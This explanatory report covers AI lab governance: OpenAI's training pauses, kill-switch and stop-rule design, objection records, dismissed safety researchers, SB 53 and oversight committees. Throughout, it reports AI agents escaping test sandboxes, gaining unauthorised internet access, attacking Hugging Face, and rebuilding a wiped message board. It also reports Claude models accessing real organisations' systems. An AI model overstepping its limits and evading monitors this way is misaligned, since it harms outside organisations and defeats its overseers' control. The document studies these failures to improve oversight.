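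*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI has since published (2026), partly supports the employees. It says that before the attack the company had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The employees may have had other tests in mind, but they made the same kind of complaint.

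The unauthorised traffic that engineers noticed in May was a second missed chance. OpenAI reported that the leaders who handled detection and response on 5 July did not know how significant the traffic was. The company discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The employees' warning reached people who could have stopped the tests but kept to the schedule. The signs in May apparently never reached the right leaders in a form they could use. Giving specialists the right to halt a test might have helped when the employees raised their warning. It would have helped in May only if the team that saw the traffic had recognised it as a reason to stop.

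### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced a pause over a different problem on the day it discovered the attack. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had withdrawn a model built for long tasks from internal use because the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. It restored limited access after writing new tests, training the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and starting to monitor whole tasks instead of single actions.

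The attack led to a much larger halt. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from producing output in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed each job and let some resume under tighter controls while the rest waited for repairs. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence about how the model behaved. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August in a statement signed only with the company's name, and wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

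On 20 September, about a month after that announcement, a model under test again gained unauthorised access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time. It published a technical report on 25 September, and Micah Carroll, its RSI Preparedness Lead, wrote on X that the models would stay stopped until the company had strengthened its systems. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems again to look for others.

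OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It had set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems, and before resuming, it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. It also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, so the public could not object beforehand. The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

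OpenAI has not made clear who decided on any of these pauses. In September it stressed that "people" still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems (Fortune, 2026), but that could mean safety researchers or the chief executive. Carroll's job title suggests that a specialist decided, but Carroll may have announced a decision someone else made. Constantin took the August slowdown as a sign that something inside OpenAI could still stop a model, whatever had happened to the preparedness team.

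Executives must at least have agreed to the longer pauses, since no specialist team could stop a company's main research for two weeks without their consent. But outsiders don't know what the specialists had asked for. If they wanted four weeks and the executives allowed two, the executives overruled them, even though the pause made the executives look cautious.

People with the right to halt a test can use it only if they know something is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Nobody could have halted those tests in time, because the company didn't know what the models were doing.

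### From the alert to the stop

Since August, OpenAI has had a rule for urgent cases. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the run unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop.

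During the incident on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), which quotes the company's technical report. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear whether they spent that time deciding what to do or trying to make the stop work.

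Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI said in November it could now cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A researcher or an automated monitor may make that decision, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The monitor is another AI model, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. By these accounts, nobody has to ask an executive first. It is unclear whether a researcher may stop a colleague's job, or whether an executive may reverse the stop.

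CIOL noted that OpenAI has also not published how often anyone has used the tool, or how many of the stops were false alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They would accept a company's admission that it has not yet stopped anything.

### How many people it should take to stop a run

OpenAI's August rule names three teams but leaves open whether one of them may pause a run alone or all three must agree. The difference can be large. Suppose five reviewers watch a run, and each has a 60 percent chance of spotting a real danger and a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm when the run is safe.

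Suppose five specialists judge a run independently, and each misses a real danger 40 percent of the time and objects to a safe run 2 percent of the time. If any one of them can stop the run, the group misses a danger only when all five do, about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵), and stops a safe run about 9.6 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). If three must agree, the group almost never stops a safe run, but it misses a danger about 32 percent of the time.

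| Who can stop the run | Real dangers missed | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One appointed reviewer | 40% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 1% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five together | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Any three of five together | 32% | 0.008% |

The best rule depends on how common real dangers are and how much disruption a needless stop causes. Suppose one run in 100 is dangerous and the company carries out 10,000 runs. Requiring two reviewers to agree to a stop, instead of three, catches 23 more dangers and causes about 37 more needless stops, which is clearly worthwhile. Letting one reviewer act alone catches about eight more dangers but causes more than 900 additional needless stops, or about 119 for each extra danger caught. That may still be worthwhile if a needless stop lasts an hour and a missed danger means a break-in at another company. If every stop lasted a week, requiring two reviewers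 would probably be better.

These figures assume that when one reviewer misses a danger, the others are no more likely to miss it. That assumption fails when colleagues read the same evidence. If the records leave out something an agent did, all five will miss it. After OpenAI's September incident, for example, a review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected. Five people relying on the same monitor's alerts would have been no more likely to catch those cases than one.

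Suppose instead that in one dangerous run out of five, the records in the example contain no sign of the danger. In the other four, each reviewer has a 75 percent chance of seeing it, so each still spots 60 percent of dangers overall. If any one reviewer may stop the run, the group now misses about 20 percent of dangers instead of 1 percent. If three must agree, it misses about 28 percent. Letting one person act alone is still safer, but by much less than before.

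Shared evidence also weakens the protection against false stops. A harmless but alarming log entry may worry all five reviewers at once, in which case requiring three to agree doesn't prevent the stop. A company would therefore gain more from giving its reviewers different evidence than from adding a sixth who sees the same evidence. One reviewer might read the agents' messages while another watches the network traffic, and each could write down a judgement before hearing from the others.

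### One person to stop, several to restart

Many organisations let one person stop dangerous work. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the examples of a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the countdown, and Toyota's production lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. An AI company could adopt this rule and also require several people to approve a restart.

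Stopping a run and restarting it differ enough to justify different rules. A mistaken stop wastes time, while a mistaken restart may harm people outside the company. A run may also need to be stopped within minutes, but once it has stopped there is time to show three people the evidence. If all three must agree to a restart, and their error rates are the same as before, they will approve a restart despite an unrepaired danger about 6 percent of the time and block a safe one about 6 percent of the time, again assuming that they make mistakes independently.

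OpenAI's experience suggests that deciding when to restart is harder than deciding to halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July the company rebuilt a service its agents had been misusing and wiped a message board the agents had set up, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests resuming. The improvements announced in August did not prevent the September incident. Thezvi, who praised OpenAI for the July pause, warned against fixing one fault after another without dealing with the models' underlying tendency to get round restrictions. Whoever approves a restart should therefore ask both whether the company has fixed the specific fault and whether it understands why the model misbehaved.

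However, a company that waited for perfect security would never restart training, since determined testers will nearly always find another flaw. OpenAI said its own tests before the October restart had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. That is a reasonable kind of standard, but the result would be more convincing if someone outside the company had confirmed it before training resumed.

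A strict restart rule can also discourage people from stopping anything. An engineer who knows that a halt will last an hour may stop a run on a suspicion. If restarting needs three signatures and usually takes a week, the engineer may wait to be sure, and the company will lose the speed it gained by letting one person act. The remedy is to match the restart requirements to what happened. Two people from different teams could quickly clear a false alarm, while a run that had crossed a security boundary would need a fuller review. Each approver would also need a deputy, so that one person's absence doesn't block a restart.

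OpenAI chose a much less demanding process for its long-running model. A monitor can pause a session, but the user alone can decide that the alarm was false and let the model continue. Users know best what they asked for, and requiring three signatures for every interrupted task would be impractical. But users also want the task finished, which gives them a reason to dismiss a real alarm. The equivalent in a training run would be letting the research team clear its own alarms, as the shuttle's booster manager could waive his own launch constraint.

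At least one approver should therefore have no responsibility for the schedule. Executives should still have a say in a long pause, because how much delay the company should accept to reduce a risk is a question of values. They can settle part of this beforehand by deciding which events stop a run and how many false alarms they will tolerate, much as stock exchanges set in advance the price level at which trading stops. Executives should also be able to halt a run themselves. But if an executive can restart a run alone, they can reverse a specialist's decision to stop it as soon as they learn of it.

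## Recording disagreement and protecting those who object

The disputes over Google's Bard, Meta's chatbots and the Tumbler Ridge shooting remain unsettled partly because outsiders have not seen a full written record of the objections and the responses to them. A fixed procedure for objections would have left better evidence and might have changed some of the decisions.

### A procedure for objections

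A workable procedure has five steps:

1. When the question first comes up, the company names the person who will decide it.
2. A specialist who objects does so in writing before the decision, giving the evidence, how sure they are and what they would do instead.
3. The person deciding answers in writing and says which part of the objection they reject, and why.
4. If the specialist still objects, the dispute goes to the next person on a list drawn up in advance, who has to answer by a fixed time.
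5. Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it later.

The rules also have to cover what happens if nobody answers an objection. If the release goes ahead, an executive can override any objection by ignoring it. If the release waits, the executive has a reason to reply, but a specialist could stall it by objecting repeatedly. Allowing one escalation per decision would limit the delay. With one day for the executive to answer and two for the board committee, an objection could delay a release by up to three days, unless the committee asked for more time.

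When a decision is urgent, the written record should come afterward. An engineer who sees an AI agent attacking another company should stop the run and write down the reasons the same day. An investigator who wants to report a user to the police may need an answer by phone within the hour, and both people on the call can then record what they said.

The procedure suits objections that a specialist would want a director to read. If staff used it for every disagreement, nobody would have time to answer each one properly. The two sides can also save time by first writing down the facts they agree on, as in NASA's dissent process.

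### The decision record

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company complete a record before acting on any important decision and add the results later. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. If an executive overrode a warning, the record would include that executive's name.

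This invented example records one override:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release model K4 to all paying customers on 12 March. |
| Who supplied the evidence | The biosecurity team, led by R. Haddad. Three of five planned tests are finished. K4 gave useful answers to 14 percent of dangerous questions; our limit is 20 percent. |
| Who challenged it | R. Haddad, 9 March: "Wait until 22 March for the two tests of long laboratory tasks. I put the chance that K4 exceeds the limit on them at 10 percent." |
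| Who decided | P. Lindqvist, chief executive, 10 March. Challenge overridden: "Our filter blocked 97 percent of dangerous questions last week, and K4 fixes a fault that is costing customers money." |
| Could it be undone? | Partly. We can withdraw K4 within an hour, but users will keep whatever they have learned. |
| What happened | Both tests finished on 22 March, with results of 11 and 16 percent. We knew of no misuse by 1 June. |

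A director who read this on 10 March could have spotted a gap in Lindqvist's answer. Haddad was worried about long laboratory tasks, but the filter's 97 percent figure came from a test on single questions. While there was still time to postpone the release, the director could have asked whether the filter also worked on long tasks.

Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary showing who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and the result. The supervisor would keep the challenger's name private so that junior staff could object without being punished for it.

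Rosenbacke and colleagues also set four tests for a company that claims someone inside it can say no. The company must give a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. K4's developer might answer that Lindqvist decides on releases under a rule that took effect on 1 January. It might add that specialists challenged 30 of 200 recorded decisions and executives changed 9 of those 30, and that an outside observer watched staff cut off a model on 4 February.

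Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the last of these numbers the most informative, but it is easy to misread. Executives could raise it by accepting trivial objections, and a low number could mean that they ignore good advice or that the advice is usually wrong. If staff tell executives what those executives already believe, there will be few challenges to count.

### Objections to keeping records

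A company can keep careful records that have no effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the name on a record is "decoration" if it can have no consequences, and that staff may log a challenge only after the decision, when it can no longer matter. Automatic timestamps would expose late entries, but they would not help if the executive who wrote the record were its only reader. At least one other reader needs the power to reverse the decision.

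Recording objections can also make specialists less candid. Even if the company withholds the challenger's name from the public, the executive who has to answer the objection can probably guess which of five biosecurity specialists wrote it. Some specialists may leave out some of their concerns. Others may object to every release so that nobody can blame them for an accident. Asking for a probability and an alternative makes these routine objections easier to detect, because a reviewer can later compare a specialist's estimates with what happened.

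A company's lawyers may object that written warnings will help people who sue it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, for example, accuses OpenAI of testing models "it knew to be dangerous", and a written warning that executives had read would be useful evidence for such a claim. But employees put their worries in emails whether or not there is a form for them, as staff at OpenAI and Meta did. A careful reply would then help the company's defence more than silence, and the risk that a bad reply would hurt it gives executives a reason to think before they answer.

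Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that personal exposure also has a drawback, because people who fear blame choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. In an AI company, that might mean withholding a useful model because nobody gets sued over a delay. They propose that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would check the evidence, the stated uncertainty, the written answer and whether the executive had not retaliated against the critic. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would then be "defended by its record".

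Punishing executives only when an override ends badly can miss most careless decisions. Suppose executives make 100 careful overrides, of which 5 percent end badly, and 100 careless ones, of which 10 percent do. A company that punished every bad outcome would punish 5 careful overrides and 10 careless ones, and leave the other 90 careless ones unpunished. Outcomes are still some evidence of carelessness, since 10 of the 15 bad outcomes followed careless decisions.

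The K4 record shows a weakness in the proposed standard. Lindqvist disclosed the evidence, left Haddad's risk estimate in the record, replied in writing and did not punish anyone, so the decision passes on all four points even though the reply did not address the objection. Reviewers also have to judge whether the reply addresses the objection, which requires some technical knowledge.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a public review after a serious bad outcome or a credible sign that the process had failed, so most of the 90 careless decisions that ended well would probably never be reviewed. A company could also review a random sample of overrides that caused no trouble, and give reviewers only the part of the record written before the decision. They would then read Lindqvist's answer without knowing that both test results were under the limit.

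Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The researchers also concede that the theories they draw on do not show that such review would work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot read. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

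The dismissals followed a leak inquiry, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to auto-delete. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

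The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

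According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove that access. She also wrote that she told the executive as soon as she had opened a sensitive message by mistake.

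OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The statement, which Financial Express printed in full, refers to a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter the researchers had published the day before. OpenAI said it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns, and that it had supported these researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. It gave no more specific reasons, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted, and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

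OpenAI's written rules give its account some support. Its *Raising Concerns Policy*, issued in January (OpenAI, 2026), lists using unapproved communication channels and mishandling restricted data as examples of misconduct. But the policy isn't evidence that the researchers broke these rules, or that OpenAI enforces them equally. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them too, OpenAI could cite a real violation and still have chosen whom to punish because of what they had said. How it treated other employees who broke the same rules would be good evidence either way. The deleted messages might also have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's suspicion.

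Neither side mentions any investigation except OpenAI's own. The researchers also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Later in October, OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research had assessed its safety systems from inside the company, so it had not cut ties with METR by then.

### Why the dispute discourages objections

If OpenAI's account is right, its remaining employees still don't know which message or file the three lost their jobs over, so their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators, even where the company allows contact. If the researchers are right, the safest course is to stop objecting. Employees who can't tell which account is true have a reason to do both.

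An employee who mostly believes OpenAI may still keep quiet. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that the company retaliated, and think that a company that retaliates would dismiss one objector in four. Objecting then carries a 5 percent risk of losing a well-paid job, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Many employees might accept that risk to stop a release that could kill thousands. Fewer would accept it to pursue odd network traffic, which OpenAI badly needed somebody to do in May.

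Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable. OpenAI's promise to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes may not reassure people who have read Wang's account of the email.

The company could reduce the damage without publishing anything private. It could give each of the three the specific allegations in writing, and tell all staff which tools they may use with outside evaluators, a rule Korbak has asked for. It could also have someone outside management review any dismissal of an employee who had recently raised a safety concern. The company could still dismiss a researcher who had leaked its secrets.

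### Internal reporting channels

The objection procedure is meant for the specialists responsible for a decision. Other employees, and specialists whose own manager is blocking them, need a different route.

OpenAI has had a 24-hour anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. Under the January policy, its compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts in the subject. The team may conclude that the right people are already handling the decision, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. For reports of misconduct, such as false expenses, it aims to reply within two working days and give an update within 30, but the main text of the policy sets no such times for safety concerns, such as a weak safeguard.

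The AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI's) *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) nevertheless called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had advised OpenAI on what to change in the previous version, so it was partly assessing the response to its own advice.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has published its rules for reporting those breaches, but AIWI points out that the rules do not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under unpublished policies. A channel for reporting broken promises also covers less when a company weakens its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

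Other companies have disclosed less. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

### Whom California's SB 53 protects

An employee who doesn't trust the company's channels may go to the authorities. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, protects some employees who do. Its text, published by FindLaw, adds to an older state law that covers employees in every industry. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the two laws interact.

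| Who | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
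| Any employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, an employee who can investigate or correct it, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | Nothing | Nobody |

Employees in both protected groups need reasonable cause to believe what they report. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. LawAI considers their exclusion a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors to test their models. It thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they count as an employee.

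The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The concern of an OpenAI investigator who objected to the decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user would probably fall outside this definition, because the danger was a person with a gun and the likely toll was below 50. The employees who warned about unmonitored tests would have a better claim, because agents could attack other companies on their own, but they would still need reasonable cause to believe the damage could reach the threshold.

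It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee, and a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow, while LawAI reads it as probably including most people who work on AI safety. The law's list of recipients omits the public, journalists and organisations such as METR, although Tech Policy Press describes the law as protecting employees who warn the public. An employee who sent evidence to such an organisation without permission could therefore not rely on these provisions.

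SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported a danger. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. OpenAI's directors should therefore learn of some concerns without having to suspect a problem first. However, LawAI found that employees may use the channel if they report in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore be unprotected if the company found out who they were.

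An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. If Korbak sued, he would first have to establish that his warnings about monitoring concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If he then met the employee's burden of proof, OpenAI would have to prove its claims about sensitive information in court. A judge considering a temporary order must also take into account whether the company's action would frighten other employees out of using their rights.

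Under SB 53, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, but up to $1 million for other violations. LawAI doubts that such a small fine would deter a large developer, but thinks damages and court orders in an employee's own lawsuit might.

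## Checking executives from outside management

A record of an objection is most useful if someone outside management can see it and act on it. That could be a director, an outside assessor or a public official. To judge each of them, it helps to ask what they can see, whether they can stop a decision, who appoints them, and whether they have ever used their power.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

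OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), it could only make recommendations to the full board. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of four board directors on the committee, so he helped review decisions for which he was responsible. Five of the company's technical leaders also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness and security.

In September 2024 the committee became independent of management, with the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The members named in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) did not include Altman or the technical leaders, which made the committee more independent of Altman but removed the people who ran the safety teams. Company leadership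 would brief the committee on test results, and representatives of the safety teams would have "regular engagement" with it.

It gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these terms:

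- The committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
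- When the company's directors decide safety questions, they must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

The last term addresses the conflict of interest that weakens an executive's claim to the final say. But it binds only directors, and many overrides happen below the board, as when a vice-president tells worried engineers to keep to the launch date. A director could also sincerely vote for a risky release, because faster access to a useful product may count as part of the mission.

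The conditions also give outsiders a kind of representative. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Only Delaware's voters elect the attorney general, but this still gives the public more say than it has over OpenAI's chief executive.

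The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence appeared in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance by members of two advocacy groups, quotes the testimony.

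The committee has therefore used its power, but Kolter's account leaves out which models it delayed, for how long, and what OpenAI's specialists had recommended. The committee may have reversed a decision by executives to overrule specialists who wanted more time, or it may have delayed models that the specialists had cleared.

The members are less separate from the company than the committee's position in the foundation suggests. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain pointed out that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, which appears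 to meet Delaware's condition that, within a year, a second director serve only the foundation.

### Why a committee can miss an override

Suppose a biosecurity team asks for two more weeks of tests and the chief executive refuses. Management then tells the committee that the model scored below the danger limit on every completed test and that its filter works well. Both statements are true, so the directors have no reason to suspect a dispute. They have the right to ask for the team's recommendation, but no one has told them that it differs from the decision. The officials in charge of Challenger's launch were similarly unaware that engineers had objected to it.

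Former OpenAI directors described a similar problem in Musk's lawsuit. Tasha McCauley testified that the earlier board was not confident that it "could make informed decisions", Courthouse News reported. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

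Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said that this was incorrect and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati worked inside the company and could ask the lawyers, but a part-time director who heard the same assurance might well have accepted it.

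Musk lost the case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told his colleagues. Most of this testimony is also about a period before the committee existed.

The attack on Hugging Face tested the new arrangement. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

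Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The review comes from groups that considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, and the committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. If it has none, a few part-time directors have to rely on the managers they are supposed to check.

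The simplest remedy is for specialists to send each recommendation to the committee and the executive at the same time. OpenAI's 2023 rules came close to this by giving the board documents automatically. The committee could also check a random sample of decisions. Suppose executives make 40 major safety decisions a year, and in four of them management's summary hides an override. If directors pick five decisions at random and read the original files, they have a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If they pick ten, the chance is 70 percent. Executives who can't predict which files the directors will open have a reason to report every dispute. Sampling would still miss questions that nobody asked the specialists, because the files would contain no recommendation. To find those cases, directors would have to talk to staff without a manager in the room.

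### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside check on executives is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trustees normally learn of a risk report after management has approved it, and they can't halt a release themselves. If they thought the board was letting executives ignore good advice, they could choose different directors.

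The trust's power to appoint directors is better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions than a single one, because new directors might prevent future reckless releases but could not undo a past one. The trust has appointed directors, but that doesn't show whether it has ever objected to a release. OpenAI's committee has more direct power, but it also overlaps more with the company it checks. At both companies, how well the check works depends on whether anyone other than management tells the overseers about a dispute.

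### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors could provide that second source of information. Until recently, OpenAI controlled much of what they could say. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation investigated on site for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and that one investigator later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

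In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms, which differ considerably.

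| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than the survey it had proposed |
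| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

OpenAI chose all four assessors, and the published terms cover what they may see and publish. Nothing in the terms suggests that an assessor could delay a release.

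Critics said the programme offered much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

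OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

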